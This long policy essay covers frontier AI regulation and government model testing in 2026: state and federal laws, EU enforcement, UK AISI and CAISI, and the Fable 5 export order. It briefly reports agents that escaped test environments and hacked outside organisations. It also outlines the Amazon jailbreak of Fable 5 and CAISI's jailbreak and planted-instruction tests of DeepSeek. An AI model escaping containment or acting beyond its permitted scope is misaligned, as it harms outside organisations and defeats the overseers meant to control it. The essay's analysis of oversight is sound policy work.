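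Still, the pattern rests on CSIS's comparison of only six state bills, of which three had become law, one had been vetoed and two were pending. Illinois is now an exception, having since adopted the requirement that California and New York dropped. Utah is another, because its modest bill, HB 286, failed. The bill had the same compute threshold as SB 53 and similar duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the Trump administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. A bill's prospects evidently depend on who opposes it as well as how strict it is.

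### Do these laws change what companies do?

The laws mostly codify what the leading developers already do. CSIS cites University of Oxford research that found a close match between the companies' own safety frameworks and the EU Code. Influence ran in more than one direction. Many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on the European and American rules at the same time. Bengio, for example, had supported SB 1047 shortly before he began work on the Code.

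Writing an existing practice into law can still be useful because it creates legal consequences when a company stops following the practice. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own published framework, and California can fine it if it doesn't. The developer can change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore lawfully drop its pledge to pause as long as it explained why. The law protects the public much better against companies secretly weakening their commitments than against companies doing so openly.

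The laws probably have more effect on companies that were behind. Meta and xAI had already promised frameworks in Seoul, but they were among the companies that published new or fuller ones as legal deadlines approached. This suggests that a legal deadline has some effect beyond that of a voluntary one.

Illinois's law goes furthest beyond what companies were already doing, because it requires annual audits. OpenAI and Anthropic still endorsed it, as Beier and MacCarthy note. If the six signatories of the Accord hire auditors by the end of 2026 as agreed, the requirement will largely match their practice by the time it begins in 2028. It would matter most to a company that later wanted to stop its audits, perhaps after an embarrassing finding, because the law would require them to continue.

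### The enforcement record

The European Commission has much stronger powers than any American state. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

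The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, including security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some of the companies contacted were Chinese. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate the company's model if the answers aren't enough.

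The summer's break-ins became the first real test of the law in October. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the same report. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that enforcement had begun but didn't name the companies.

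But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might let the Commission apply the Act. However, that phrase normally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI hadn't planned any attack. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued instead that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the European market.

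If the official is right, the Commission can act after an escape but may not be able to force a developer to build a safer testing environment beforehand. That would be an odd result for a law meant to prevent serious incidents. Virkkunen has claimed that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. If the companies reject this broader reading, a court would probably have to settle it.

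The AI Office also has limited staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in June 2026. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a simple majority of the panel can send an alert that allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model or place it under the stricter duties.

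No fine or binding order against a model developer under the Act had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a regulator to open and finish a major case, so this doesn't show that the Commission is reluctant to punish developers. In the United States, SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and no penalty under it appears to be public. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

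### Will Congress override the states?

The technology industry would rather follow one federal law than a different law in each state. Under federal preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out that only Congress, not the president alone, has the power to do this.

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. President Trump responded that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion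 Draft* (2026) describes a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia objected to the freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

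Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. It would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

The bill would also let the federal government issue emergency orders against a model that threatened an imminent catastrophe. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day. The developer could ask for a rapid hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. These orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. That would prevent a repeat of June's export controls on Anthropic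 if the administration's reason was an imminent catastrophe, but perhaps not if it gave another reason.

The November elections changed the prospects for preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption", meaning that federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. If the federal law required an audit every two years, Illinois could still require annual audits under Trahan's revision, but might be unable to under the July version of the bill.

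Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. The original bill went to committee the day it was introduced and will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the old one passes it first. A new version would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects state laws to remain the standard companies must meet, and notes that Trump's administration has opposed binding safety mandates.

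Democrats can now block a law that overrides strong state rules, and Trump can probably block one that adds strong federal rules. But the administration can still pressure states without Congress. Its letter helped stop the bill in Utah. In Colorado, the Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI law, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

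## Can governments test and restrain frontier models themselves?

Current laws mostly leave developers to test their own models. A regulator that doubts the results needs people who can repeat the tests and the legal authority to act on what they find. Britain and the United States have each set up a public laboratory to test models, UK AISI and CAISI respectively. In June 2026 the American government forced two frontier models off the market within hours, but CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision.

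### Money, staff and pay

UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. It has £66 million a year, according to its website, and about 200 staff, according to its June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
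|---|---|---|
| Annual budget, mid-2026 | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, or $15 million with borrowed money |
| Staff | About 200, more than half of them technical | Less than a third of UK AISI's number |
| Place in government | Inside a ministry | Inside the Commerce Department's standards agency |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Publications | Research, testing software and a report on AI trends | Assessments of individual models, until June 2026 |

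Press reports disagree about CAISI's budget. Axios put it at $15 million in July, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published in November, put it at $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains the difference. CAISI has $10 million from Congress, plus a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that it is to spend over two years. Adding half the loan to the money from Congress gives Axios's figure.

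This also explains why Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press reports about eight times. The higher figure for CAISI's budget is a better guide to what it can spend in 2026, while the lower figure better reflects what it can rely on after the loan runs out.

Either sum is far below what CAISI's supporters think it needs. The Institute for Progress puts the need at $84 million a year, and Representative Jay Obernolte puts it closer to $100 million. But his bill to give CAISI a basis in law would authorise only $20 million a year, because House rules cap the amount.

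Money matters mainly because governments compete with industry for the same people. UK AISI adds a technical allowance to its normal salaries, and most of its offers total between £65,000 and £145,000, according to an advert on Jobs Radar. Some engineers may earn more than the director, who is paid £100,000 to £162,500. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry. He wants them to join the government for "tours of duty".

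Short appointments would keep CAISI's knowledge up to date. But they can also lead to regulatory capture, because an engineer who expects to be looking for work in two years has a reason not to annoy the companies whose models she is testing.

UK AISI's larger budget doesn't fully protect it from politics either. In July 2026 a new British government disbanded the department that housed it and moved its work to a new one. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes a year, or three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. But in October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. If the institute spent that over four years, for example, its annual budget would rise by nearly half.

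### What government testers have found

By spring 2026 UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the department that then housed it. Its most consequential test that year was probably of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was intended for general use and has much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted partners to help them defend computer systems.

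Before Fable 5's release on 9 June, UK AISI, the US government, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to jailbreak it, or get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities, while a narrow one works only for particular requests. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak.

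A member of the House of Lords said on 16 June that UK AISI had got round the safeguards before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The peer said that some of the gaps could have let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models beforehand.

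These accounts are compatible if the institute's methods were narrow. It would help to know how long the institute took to find them, because a bypass that takes an expert 500 hours is much less dangerous than one that takes an amateur five minutes. Anthropic's total is for all testers combined.

The peer wanted UK AISI to have a legal power to delay or prevent a launch. Ministers had resisted similar proposals. In July 2025 a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That works for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because a health regulator already inspects it, but not for someone at home who asks a chatbot about nerve agents.

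Testing can still be useful without legal power. Transformer points out that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with their summer models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. A developer that learns of a weakness before launch can fix it. UK AISI also works with other parts of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre. But its claim to have "driven concrete safety improvements" is hard for outsiders to check, and the Fable case shows that a developer can learn of a problem and proceed anyway.

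CAISI has also done serious work. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In simulations, agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

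CAISI could run these tests without DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the company's models, but it would need permission to test an unreleased American model. The publication also had a political purpose. The administration's AI plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements could still be accurate, but publishing equally unflattering results about an American company would be better evidence of CAISI's independence.

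More money wouldn't immediately solve every problem with testing. Many models now work as agents, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Older methods check only the result, such as whether a flight booking is correct, so an agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass.

### CAISI's trouble in 2026

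CAISI had at least three heads in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation and made Arvind Raman, who runs the agency that contains CAISI, the center's acting director.

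CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, though it kept testing models internally. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told it to stop publishing while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model testing. The voluntary testing framework that the order required was due on 1 August, but CAISI still wasn't publishing in November.

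Because CAISI couldn't publish, the public heard the government's technical assessment from Anthropic, whose product had been tested. On 30 June the company announced that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

In October the White House planned to bring over three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. By 8 November officials at the centre had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press.

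Critics worry that the centre could lose its independence. A White House quarrel with a developer could distort its findings as easily as deference to the industry could. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security issue. He expects more secrecy and less attention to consumer and civil rights.

Supporters of the move think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The argument has some merit, because senior officials mostly made their decisions without CAISI when it was in its old position, even though it had some of the best technical staff in Washington.

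Both sides could be right, because an adviser can gain influence over a decision and lose the freedom to criticise it in public. The centre has already lost that freedom, since it no longer publishes, but its greater influence is still only predicted. The prediction would be more believable if the White House delayed or cleared a model because of the centre's results and then released enough of those results for others to check.

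### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. The order cited national security authorities and required Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it.

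Export controls normally stop sensitive goods and technology from leaving a country. They can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered immigrants using Fable 5 in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

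The trouble began when Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get information from Fable 5 that could help in a cyberattack. According to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and also competes with it for business customers. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

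David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". A person familiar with Anthropic's side told Fortune that the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had no earlier warning of a national security threat. Amodei spoke to senior officials several times and argued that the bypass was narrow. The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about whether the officials had made clear what would happen if he didn't act.

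The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms before the June order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that in February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against use in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This history is a good reason to want the government to publish its technical case for the order, though it doesn't prove that the order was retaliation.

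The shutdown also affected people who had no say in the dispute. Al Carns, a British MP, noted that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Although Britain had one of the world's best laboratories for testing the model, it had no control over whether its hospitals could keep using it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick had said the talks were making "significant progress". He later wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported.

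### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic gives its fullest account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on the market.

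If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic says it had set Fable 5 to refuse many tasks that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still be far from anything dangerous. It says the requests fell within this safety margin.

This argument is good for what Amazon found but weaker for what the same method might have found with more work. Mythos 5 is, by Anthropic's own account, better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter. An official who learned that someone had got past the filter might reasonably have worried about the next attempt. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it had an interest in that conclusion. Lutnick's remarks about progress and alignment don't show whether more work would have exposed them.

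Anthropic has since started drafting the common severity scale that was missing in June, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria, which are easy enough to try on the Amazon case:

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
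| Breadth | How many different kinds of attack it helps with | Low, on Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn the result into an attack | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | How easily someone else could find the technique | Perhaps high |

The last score could be high because, as Anthropic describes it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, a kind of request programmers make every day. So even with this scale, Anthropic could have stressed the two low scores and the government the possible high one. They would have shared a vocabulary, but they would still have needed a rule for combining the scores and someone with the authority to decide what total justifies withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

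### Restraint without an agreed standard

The order was fast, but it also shows how poorly an existing power can fit the problem. It applied only to foreigners, although a jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. The order stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to do so, it could have obeyed in full and still left the bypass open to American citizens in the United States.

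The bypass alone also can't easily explain why Mythos 5 was included. Amazon had bypassed safeguards that Anthropic had deliberately relaxed in Mythos 5, and the organisations that lost access to the model were using it to protect their systems.

Without a standard, Anthropic also couldn't know how much it had to do to get its models back. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often, passing them to an older model. Soon after Fable 5's return, users complained about restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. A company in this position has a strong incentive to block too much, because an official who sees one dangerous answer can shut the product down and frustrated users have no comparable power.

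Anthropic also promised earlier government access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. These commitments are probably good for safety, and some extended work already under way, but most have little to do with fixing one bypass. An agency that can switch off a company's best product without saying what would satisfy it can ask for almost anything. This time it got better testing, but in February the Pentagon had wanted fewer guardrails.

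CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its abilities. Transformer found that the results had little influence, and describes the decision as resulting from a struggle among Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff, business leaders and others with access to the president. More money for CAISI wouldn't have changed that, but a law could if it made the power to block a model depend on a published technical finding and gave the developer a quick way to challenge it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

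The government handled the next model, GPT-5.6, more quietly. According to DW, it asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI released it widely in July after negotiations, and Sam Altman called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, so no official is accountable if the decision was wrong.

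## How do governments get access to company models?

Governments mostly get access by asking for it. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a legal right to test a model before its release, so both depend on agreements with developers. The EU AI Office can evaluate a model on the European market without the developer's consent, but its powers over models still in development are doubtful.

The American institute, now CAISI, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* says they covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.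 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major American laboratories, a list that omits Meta.

### What happens under a testing agreement?

The main public account of these agreements is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a short announcement from the standards agency that contains CAISI. It summarises the agreements without giving their text:

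| Step | Disclosed in the announcement | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing | Whether a developer must offer every major model |
| Handover | Before public release, with more tests possible afterwards | How many days the testers get |
| Version | Often one with safeguards reduced or removed | Who chooses the version, and whether the testers get the weights |
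| Testing | Experts from other agencies may take part, and tests can run in classified settings | Which tests they run |
| Results | Developers can use them to improve products, and the government uses them to follow what AI can do | Whether the developer has to respond to the findings |
| Publication | Nothing | Whether the developer can delay, edit or block a report |
| Refusal or withdrawal | Improvements to products are voluntary | Whether a developer can leave at any time, and what follows if it does |

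The version of a model that a government tests affects what it learns. In a hypothetical test of 100 hacking tasks, a model completes 40 without safeguards, but with them it completes two and refuses most of the others. The first result indicates how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it or found a good jailbreak. The second indicates how well the safeguards work against the methods the testers tried. A government with only the public version could badly underestimate what the model can do, while one with only the unprotected version couldn't judge whether the released model would be safe.

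Classified settings are useful because some test questions are secret. An expert who checks a model's advice on nuclear weapons has to know the right answer, and can't enter it on a company's ordinary servers. CAISI also runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies who give feedback on its evaluations.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the public couldn't yet use. But it has no power to punish a developer that withholds its next model, and Tom's Hardware noted that the centre still lacked permanent legal standing. CAISI could in principle embarrass the developer by publicising the refusal, but it stopped publishing assessments in June, so the public can no longer tell when one is missing.

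### Early access under the June order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was meant to make early access more regular, at least for models that are good at hacking. It gave officials 60 days to create classified benchmarks of cyber ability and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government.

A model that scores above a classified threshold on the benchmarks becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term further. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, makes the final decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that this puts an intelligence agency, instead of a civilian body such as NIST, in charge of judging commercial products.

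A developer that takes part can do three things under the framework:

1. It can ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

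Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which can be much earlier than its public release. Press reports often describe them as running up to the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could start testing on 1 September, instead of 2 October under the press reports' reading. Earlier access gives officials more time to prepare defences, but the safeguards they test may differ from the ones the public gets. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed three days would still be within the order's terms.

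The order's benchmarks measure only cyber ability, whereas CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with pathogens might therefore never count as covered.

It is sensible to classify the benchmarks because a published threshold could help attackers work out which models are worth stealing, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But if the benchmarks are secret, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may worry their own governments by handing a model to an American spy agency.

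Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 to create a licensing system, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

### How voluntary was the delay of GPT-5.6?

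OpenAI had the next major model ready before the framework existed. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI had already shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and it shared the partners' details with them, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026) reports about 20 early customers and describes the episode as the first known case of the American government directly influencing the release schedule of a major commercial model before launch.

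The request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also took part in the discussions, according to *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*. In a memo to staff, Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He said publicly that extensive safety testing wasn't a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

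Altman's description goes further than OpenAI's announcement. Sharing a customer list keeps the government informed, but if officials can remove names from it, they are running something close to a licensing system for individual users. The White House later said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. That doesn't settle which happened, because officials could have approved each early customer without ruling on the release as a whole.

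No published account claims that officials threatened OpenAI with export controls. They may not have needed to, since OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its closest rival's best models. Suppose, again using invented figures, that agreeing to a short delay would cost a company $40 million, while an order like the one against Anthropic would cost it $800 million. The company would do better to accept the delay if it thought refusing carried more than a 5% chance of such an order, even if nobody had mentioned one.

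OpenAI might have had good reasons to cooperate anyway. A gradual release can be sensible for a model with strong cyber abilities, and Anthropic had chosen one for Mythos in April. OpenAI also said it wanted to help develop the new framework and "a repeatable process" for later releases. But after more than 700,000 hours of computing time on testing, it had concluded that GPT-5.6 didn't exceed its highest threshold for cyber danger. Altman told staff that the company didn't prefer this arrangement for the long term. The government's request therefore explains the delay better than OpenAI's safety framework does.

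The timing of the May agreements raises a similar suspicion. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews before release. The companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than a day, so the reports alone can't explain the agreements. But a company that expects compulsory testing has a reason to volunteer while it can still influence the terms.

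This kind of pressure can be good for safety. A purely voluntary system works worst with the companies that most need testing, and the possibility of an export order gives them a reason to take part. But officials can get a delay without giving a legal basis or publishing evidence, and a company that has formally agreed to the delay would find it hard to challenge in court. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, so the disputed restriction lasted just under two weeks.

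### A framework that few people have read

The administration met its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies present.

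The White House planned to show the details of its framework for testing AI models only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House still hadn't released the framework as of 10 September. No list of participating companies appears to be public either. Attendance at the August briefing is weak evidence that a company joined, since it might have attended to decide whether to join.

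Trump's order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold, but not the framework. When asked about this, a White House official told Axios that officials didn't have to "broadcast" everything unclassified. That is true, but the framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, protection against dishonest insiders and the choice of trusted partners. A company could learn how the government promises to protect its model without learning anything useful for an attack.

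The secrecy causes practical problems. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme without having seen its rules. Critics cited by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, feared that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. A bank that counts as a trusted partner, for example, could find and fix weaknesses in its software weeks before its competitors. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also objected that the public wouldn't know the criteria or the reasons for any decision.

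The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside can then catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but doesn't run directly, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the security agencies would keep the final decision.

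This would probably improve the technical work. It would do less to protect the results from politics, because these centres depend on contracts with the government whose conclusions they would be checking.

### Britain's weaker position

Leading developers agreed in principle to government testing at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but the agreement wasn't legally binding. UK AISI can't delay releases, so it has to persuade companies that its tests are worth their time. The weaknesses it found in the summer's models are good evidence that the tests are useful.

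The British government has fewer options than the American one if persuasion fails. It could try to restrict a model's sale in Britain, but it can't stop an American company from releasing the model elsewhere. UK AISI's access also depends partly on the US government. Read literally, the June export order barred all foreign nationals, including British testers, from Anthropic's models.

The new framework could make this dependence permanent. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The British government didn't respond to repeated questions about it. If UK AISI qualifies, it could receive covered models after the American government but before the public. If it doesn't, an American developer that wants its help may have to choose between the two governments' wishes. A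 British law requiring access would strengthen the institute's position with companies, but it couldn't override an American export order.

### What each side gains and risks

Government testing gives developers expertise that they can't easily buy. Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI's technical, scientific and national security knowledge complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. Companies rarely ask for more funding for the bodies that inspect them, so OpenAI probably finds the tests useful, or at least prefers them to a sudden export order.

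Governments get to examine models they couldn't otherwise see, and their staff learn from working with those models. Early access also gives governments time to act. If a new model can find a flaw in the software that hospitals use, a month's warning may be enough to fix it.

However, the arrangement makes testers dependent on the companies they test. An institute that needs permission to examine the next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. No public evidence shows that CAISI or UK AISI has done this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it when they can't see the findings. Companies also take a risk if they hand over the weights of a model without safeguards, because they have to trust the government to protect the weights from spies and disloyal staff.

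People may also mistake government testing for government approval. A test may last only a few days and cover only hacking and weapons, and the developer may ignore the results, as Anthropic apparently did with some of UK AISI's findings on Fable 5. The company can still truthfully advertise that the government tested its model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and few customers will ask how long the testing lasted.

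A short public notice after each test would reduce this risk. It could state which version was tested, how many days the test lasted, what kinds of danger it covered, and whether the developer fixed what the testers found, without revealing how to misuse the model. A developer might object to the last item because it would show customers which warnings the company had chosen not to act on.

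## What do universities, civil society and industry bodies contribute?

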